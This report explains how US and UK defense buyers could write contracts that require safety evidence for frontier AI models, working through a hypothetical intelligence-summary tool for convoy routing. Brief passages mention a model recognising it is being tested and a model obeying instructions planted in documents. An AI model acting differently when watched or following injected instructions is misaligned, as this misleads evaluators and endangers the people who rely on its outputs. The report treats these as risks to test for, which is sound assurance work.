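The basic tool is the contract data requirements list, a form on which the program office, the team that manages a purchase, enters each document it wants and when the contractor must deliver it. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) DD Form 1423*, the completed form obliges the contractor to deliver the data. An office can order test data, algorithms or design details, and tie delivery to a date or to an event such as a design review. Under the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*, the form is always an exhibit to the contract.

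Main contractors can use the same form with their subcontractors, according to EverySpec, a library of military standards. A company that builds a planning tool on another developer's model could therefore use it to order evidence from that developer.

Each entry usually cites a data item description, which is a standard template for the document's content and format. Existing templates cover hazard analyses, safety assessment reports, and the safety effects of proposed engineering changes. *MIL-HDBK-245D*, a Pentagon handbook on describing contract work, warns that recording and delivering data in a set format raises costs. The Department of Defense's *Contract Data Requirements List* (2001), an older edition of the form, gives an average of 110 hours per response. At that rate, a vendor that delivered ten items every quarter would spend 4,400 hours a year on them, or $660,000 at an assumed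 $150 an hour. That is about 0.3 percent of a $200 million contract and 66 percent of a $1 million contract.

### Recording missing evidence as risk

The form only orders documents, but a contract can also cite a standard for the safety work behind them, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. Under this standard, the contractor identifies hazards, rates the severity and likelihood of each, reduces the risk, and verifies that the reduction works. The remaining risk then needs formal acceptance by a government official with the right authority. All of this is recorded in a hazard tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see, and the government gets the right to use the data for its own purposes.

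An office that cites the standard in a contract has to name any optional tasks it wants, such as a particular hazard analysis. If the contract names none, only the definitions and general requirements apply.

For software, MIL-STD-882E doesn't rely on a probability of failure, because past data can't supply one. It combines the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. Where a failure could kill someone, the requirements are as follows, with in-depth safety testing in every case:

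| Role of the software | What the program must analyze | Risk recorded if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls hardware, alone or with time for a separate safety system to step in | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |
| Issues commands that someone else must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent backups | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
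| Supplies information that influences decisions | Requirements and architecture | Medium |

If the contractor skips the work, the program manager must decide in writing whether to pay for it or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. This rule suits AI fairly well, because nobody can analyze a frontier model's weights the way an engineer analyzes code. A program that used such a model to control dangerous hardware would therefore have to record a High risk, though the standard doesn't prevent the official from accepting it.

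MIL-STD-882E is also dated. Slides from a 2023 conference of the NDIA, a defense industry association, note that it has no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. A year later, Pentagon slides for the NDIA reported 62 gaps in the standard and plans for two further editions. The version in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is still a light revision.

The US military also certifies its own aircraft, using a handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516. Engineers choose the criteria that fit the aircraft, and each criterion comes with a standard and a way to show compliance. A neural network that steered a drone would have to satisfy these criteria, but a chatbot that helped plan the drone's mission normally wouldn't because it isn't part of the aircraft, even though its mistakes could also get people killed.

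### What weakens these tools for AI

Frontier models are mostly commercial products. Under long-standing federal rules, the Pentagon buys commercial software under the license the public gets, and it can't require technical information the vendor doesn't normally give the public. It could therefore require a published system card, but probably not the test logs behind it. The vendor can still agree to supply more. The defense rules also exempt modifications the government has paid for, so the Pentagon could require documentation of military tuning it funded.

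Many AI deals are not subject to these rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 agreements with the Pentagon were "other transactions", a type of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement regulations to attract companies that avoid ordinary defense work. The standard forms apply only if the parties agree to use them. The limits on asking for technical information don't apply automatically either, so a well-prepared office could negotiate more access than under an ordinary contract, while one in a hurry could end up with almost none.

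The government usually gets broad rights to data it paid for and narrow rights to data a company developed at its own expense. It generally can't share the company-funded data with outside companies, apart from certain support contractors. An office that wants an independent laboratory to examine a developer's internal test results should therefore make sure the contract allows this from the start.

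### What Britain asks for

Britain makes fewer allowances for commercial products. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), or Defence Standard 00-056, applies equally to custom and off-the-shelf products. The ministry can remove requirements that don't fit a particular purchase. Bidders must submit a table of the clauses they will and won't meet, with reasons. An AI vendor might negotiate away many of the clauses, but the ministry would know which ones before it chose a supplier.

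The contractor must keep a hazard log and enough information for someone to review and repeat all the safety-relevant design and analysis. If the ministry appoints an independent safety auditor, the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access. Taken literally, the duty to make work repeatable would cover a frontier model's training run, but only the developer has the data and computers to repeat that, so a realistic version would cover the evaluations instead.

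A separate Ministry of Defence directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), sets rules for how the ministry's staff develop and buy AI. It states that machine learning often breaks traceability at the level of detailed software requirements. For learned behavior, a project must instead show that the training method and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement, and it must document the origin of all training and test data. Frontier developers don't normally disclose enough for a buyer to do either.

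Under JSP 936, the ministry's teams are expected to build their own ability to fill the gap when a supplier's evidence is insufficient. For some applications the uncertainty will be too great, and in those cases "AI must not be adopted". This is stricter than MIL-STD-882E, which allows an authorized official to accept a High risk.

It is less clear how far Britain follows its own rules. A cover note describes JSP 936 as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) found practical difficulties in applying the directive's requirements. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the directive's demand for continued monitoring has not yet become concrete contract terms. The British documents are therefore a good guide to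 what a buyer should ask for, but weak evidence that a frontier developer would supply it.

### Six features a contract could include

*A frozen version* is the easiest feature to require. The vendor would deliver a dated snapshot of the model with a checksum, and a list of the prompts, filters, tools and settings around it. It would have to give notice and an impact analysis before changing any of these, whereas the GSA clause allows notice afterwards. Vendors already offer dated snapshots, so the main cost is computing. A dedicated server at $50 an hour would add $438,000 a year, and the office would also have to wait for improvements. Freezing the model doesn't stop data from changing or adversaries from adapting, and CSIS warns that these changes can make a system that tested well fail six months into use.

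*Tracing military hazards to tests* is feasible for the whole system, but not for the inside of the model. The vendor would deliver a hazard log linking each hazard to a requirement, a safeguard, a test and a result. For a narrow use, two engineers and two experienced officers might need six weeks to prepare it. Buyers could use the log to confirm that someone had considered each listed hazard, but not that the list was complete.

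*Government evaluators* can test the model properly only if the developer gives them the exact configuration the office will use, with the outer filters on and off. The British and American AI institutes already get similar access by agreement. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or $135,000 at an assumed $5,000 per person-week. Unlike most testers, defense evaluators can write questions from classified material that the model can't have seen in training. They should run these tests on government-controlled computers, or the questions will leak. Even after a good result, they wouldn't know whether the model had recognized the test.

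*A signed statement of accuracy* would be a named vendor official's certification that the evidence describes the delivered version and omits no material fact. Writing it would cost little, but the checking a careful official would demand before signing, and the legal risk, would be expensive. Vendors could provide such a statement now, though their lawyers would try to narrow it. Someone would still have to read the test results, because a truthful statement can accompany poor ones.

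*Incident reports* from classified networks must come from the buyer's own staff, because a developer can monitor its public service for misuse and errors but may be unable to monitor a classified one. The developer would tell the buyer about serious failures by the same model elsewhere. Large developers already have to report some incidents under state law, but a defense office would want a lower threshold than fifty deaths. For a summarizing tool, one missed warning should be enough to require a report. People would have to spend time sorting trivial complaints from important ones, and the reports would still omit errors that nobody notices.

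*Retained records* are cheap to store. MIL-STD-882E already requires the contractor to give the government the configuration and documents behind each decision to accept risk, and the government keeps them for the life of the system. For a model, these would include the test prompts, the answers, the grading and a copy of the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Guarding that drive is expensive because the weights are worth stealing. Many developers would refuse to hand over a copy, though they might agree to keep it themselves. The records would help investigators after an accident, but they wouldn't make the model safer.

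### Who can supply what

Only the developer can identify the weights, describe the training and list the model's known weaknesses, but it can't analyze the hazards in a planning staff's work that it has never seen. The integrator, the company that connects the model to the staff's data and builds the screens they use, has to do that analysis. The buyer has to provide the real reports, describe the consequences of a mistake and decide how much risk to accept, because neither company can.

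Evidence can get lost between contractors. Defence Standard 00-056 addresses this by making each contractor record what it assumes about other companies' products and what they may assume about its own. A developer could tell an integrator, for example, that the model snapshot won't change and that the model often misses details in files longer than 200 pages. The integrator would then know to split long files. If the integrator had assumed that the model read every page equally well, comparing the records would reveal the mismatch before the model was used in an operation.

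### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a military planning staff is contracting for a language model to summarize the 400 intelligence reports it receives each day. Planners will use the summaries to choose supply convoy routes. About 20 of the reports each day warn of a threat near a route.

One hazard is that the summary leaves out a report of mines on a road, and a convoy takes that road. MIL-STD-882E would rate this catastrophic because it could kill someone. The model only supplies information, so it might belong in the bottom row of the earlier table, which requires analysis of the requirements and architecture. A cautious engineer might object that planners will rely on the summaries for critical decisions, so the design would need analysis too. If the developer won't disclose enough for that analysis, the office records a Serious risk, and a representative of the planners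 must formally agree before an official accepts the risk.

A warning on the screen telling planners to check the original reports would not be enough. Under MIL-STD-882E, programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards this severe. The integrator therefore adds a conventional program that searches the reports for map coordinates near the route and lists any that the summary doesn't cite. The trace looks like this:

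| Step | Entry in the hazard log |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits a threat and a convoy takes the dangerous road |
| Requirement | The summary cites every report of a threat within 5 kilometers of a planned route |
| Safeguard | The search program lists relevant reports that the summary missed |
| Test | Evaluators run 1,000 archived warnings through the system, with the safeguard off and then on |
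| Passing level | The model misses no more than 5, and the safeguard catches at least 95 percent of all misses in a larger test with warnings deliberately removed |

At 20 warnings a day, a model that misses 5 warnings in 1,000 would miss one about every ten days. If the search program catches 95 percent of those, one would get past both about every 200 days, assuming the two fail independently. The search program would miss a report that names a village but gives no coordinates, and if the model also tends to overlook such reports, warnings would get past both more often.

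The office could then put these deliverables in the contract:

| Deliverable | Who supplies it | When | What a public system card provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of use: the reports, the users and the decisions that may rely on summaries | Buyer | Before bidding | Nothing |
| Configuration list and checksum | Developer for the model, integrator for the rest | At delivery and each change | The model's name |
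| Hazard log with traces | Integrator and planners | At design review, then monthly | General hazards, such as deception |
| Known defects and their effect on this use | Developer and integrator | At delivery and each change | Some weaknesses, without their effect on summaries |
| Results on archived reports | Government evaluators | Before first use and each change | General accuracy scores |
| Results on reports containing instructions planted by an enemy | Developer, then integrator for the whole system | Before first use and each change | Often, results for the public version |
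| Evaluator access, with filters on and off | Developer | 30 days before first use | Nothing |
| Signed statement of accuracy | An official at each company | With each delivery | Nothing |
| Notice and impact analysis | Developer and integrator | 30 days before a change | Nothing |
| Incident reports | All three | Within 72 hours | Nothing about later incidents |
| Test records and a stored copy of the system | Integrator and developer | For the life of the system | Nothing |

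The card contributes to five of the eleven rows but completes none. Still, if it showed that the public version often obeyed instructions hidden in documents, the office could reject the model before paying anyone to test it on intelligence reports.

An office with a smaller budget could start with the statement of use, the configuration list and the test on archived reports. The office would then know what it was buying and how often the model missed a warning.

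### Would vendors agree?

A frontier developer can afford to turn the Pentagon down. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract would be 0.4 percent of that, even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year.

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the best available evidence on bargaining power. According to Vincent, Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting certain uses of its models linked to mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms because it wanted to use the software for all lawful purposes. It then designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in September.

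Anthropic kept its terms and lost the Pentagon's business. By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other vendors, which suggests it can bargain hard when several vendors have comparable models. But the move took months, and a vendor whose model is already built into many military systems is much harder to pressure than one that is still bidding.

The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use the models, and Vincent doesn't mention a refusal to supply test results, so it is weak evidence of whether vendors would withhold them. I suspect a company would more readily disclose a list of defects than give up limits it considers a matter of principle, though a real solicitation would be a better test than my guess. The dispute could also make other vendors more reluctant to admit faults if they fear that the Pentagon will exclude them.

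*AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how similar disputes could arise in Britain when supplier limits, fast procurement and operational need conflict. Buyers are best placed to settle terms on these issues while several bidders are still competing for the contract.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. In the invented example, suppose human analysts miss 2 percent of warnings and the model would miss 0.5 percent. Over six months, or 3,600 warnings, the analysts would miss about 72 and the model 18. An office that spent those six months collecting documents before using the model would have missed 54 more warnings.

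But the office can't know the 0.5 percent figure without a test. On 1,000 archived warnings, it would expect the analysts to miss about 20 and the model about 5, usually a large enough difference to tell them apart. If each check takes five minutes, two people could finish in about a week. JSP 936 allows the buyer to use this kind of comparison to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. The argument for speed is therefore a good reason to test the important things first, but not to skip testing.

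Uncertain requirements also cause delay. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes organizing defense AI evidence around explicit claims, attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements. If a vendor learns which eleven items to deliver on the first day rather than at the final review, it can prepare them while it builds the system.

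### Too few reviewers

Someone has to review the evidence that buyers require. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), from the British industry group techUK, reports that various factors limit the supply of and demand for AI assurance services. Under JSP 936, teams without enough expertise must bring in outside experts, who should also train the ministry's own staff.

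Sharing the work would help more than hiring alone. If 50 offices each spent 27 person-weeks evaluating the same model, they would need about 29 people working 46 weeks each. If one central team did that evaluation and each office spent four person-weeks testing its own use, they would need about five people. The central results would apply only to offices using the configuration the team tested, which is another reason to freeze it.

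Brundage and colleagues suggest governments could also require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster would have its own reason to examine the evidence, but it would look mainly at the losses it covered.

### Paperwork in place of judgment

An office could collect all eleven deliverables and learn nothing from them. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found companies and officials in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking what the researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge". A contract can't easily prevent this. Defence Standard 00-056 encourages a good safety culture but places no requirements on it, because a contract can't enforce one.

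A contract can, however, make decisions depend on a document. In the invented example, the model must reach a passing level in the evaluators' test, and one that misses 30 warnings can't go into use. The monthly hazard log affects use only if someone must act on it. The office could require a named officer to read the new entries each month and approve continued use, and suspend the tool if nobody does. It should drop any document that couldn't change a decision, because reviewers who have to read 40 reports will probably skim the important one.

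### When approval shields the vendor

Closer government review can also make it harder to sue the vendor. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast during training. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

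In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court reasoned that choosing a military design involves trade-offs, including between safety and combat performance, that the government should make. If juries could punish contractors for those choices, contractors would pass the cost on to the government or refuse the work.

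In the Court's example, an official orders standard helicopters by model number, and they happen to have outward-opening hatches. The government hasn't really chosen that feature, so the contractor gets no protection. An office that buys a public AI model by name is in much the same position. The vendor has a better case for protection if the office reviews and approves the filters, prompts and training of a military-tuned version. But in *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the government doesn't approve a design by signing off on it without real review.

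It is unclear how a court would apply the second condition to a model. An inspector can check whether a hatch opens as drawn, but no drawing specifies what a model's weights should do. A limit of 5 misses in 1,000 sets the required performance but leaves the design to the developer, so it supports the legal defense less well than a design specification would.

Soldiers usually can't sue the government for injuries related to their service. If the vendor also has the *Boyle* defense, an injured convoy driver may have nobody to sue. This is a drawback of detailed approval, but it doesn't justify approving a model without examining it.

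The duty to warn helps the buyer. If the developer knew its model tended to drop warnings from long files but left this off the defect list, it could lose the defense in a lawsuit over the convoy.
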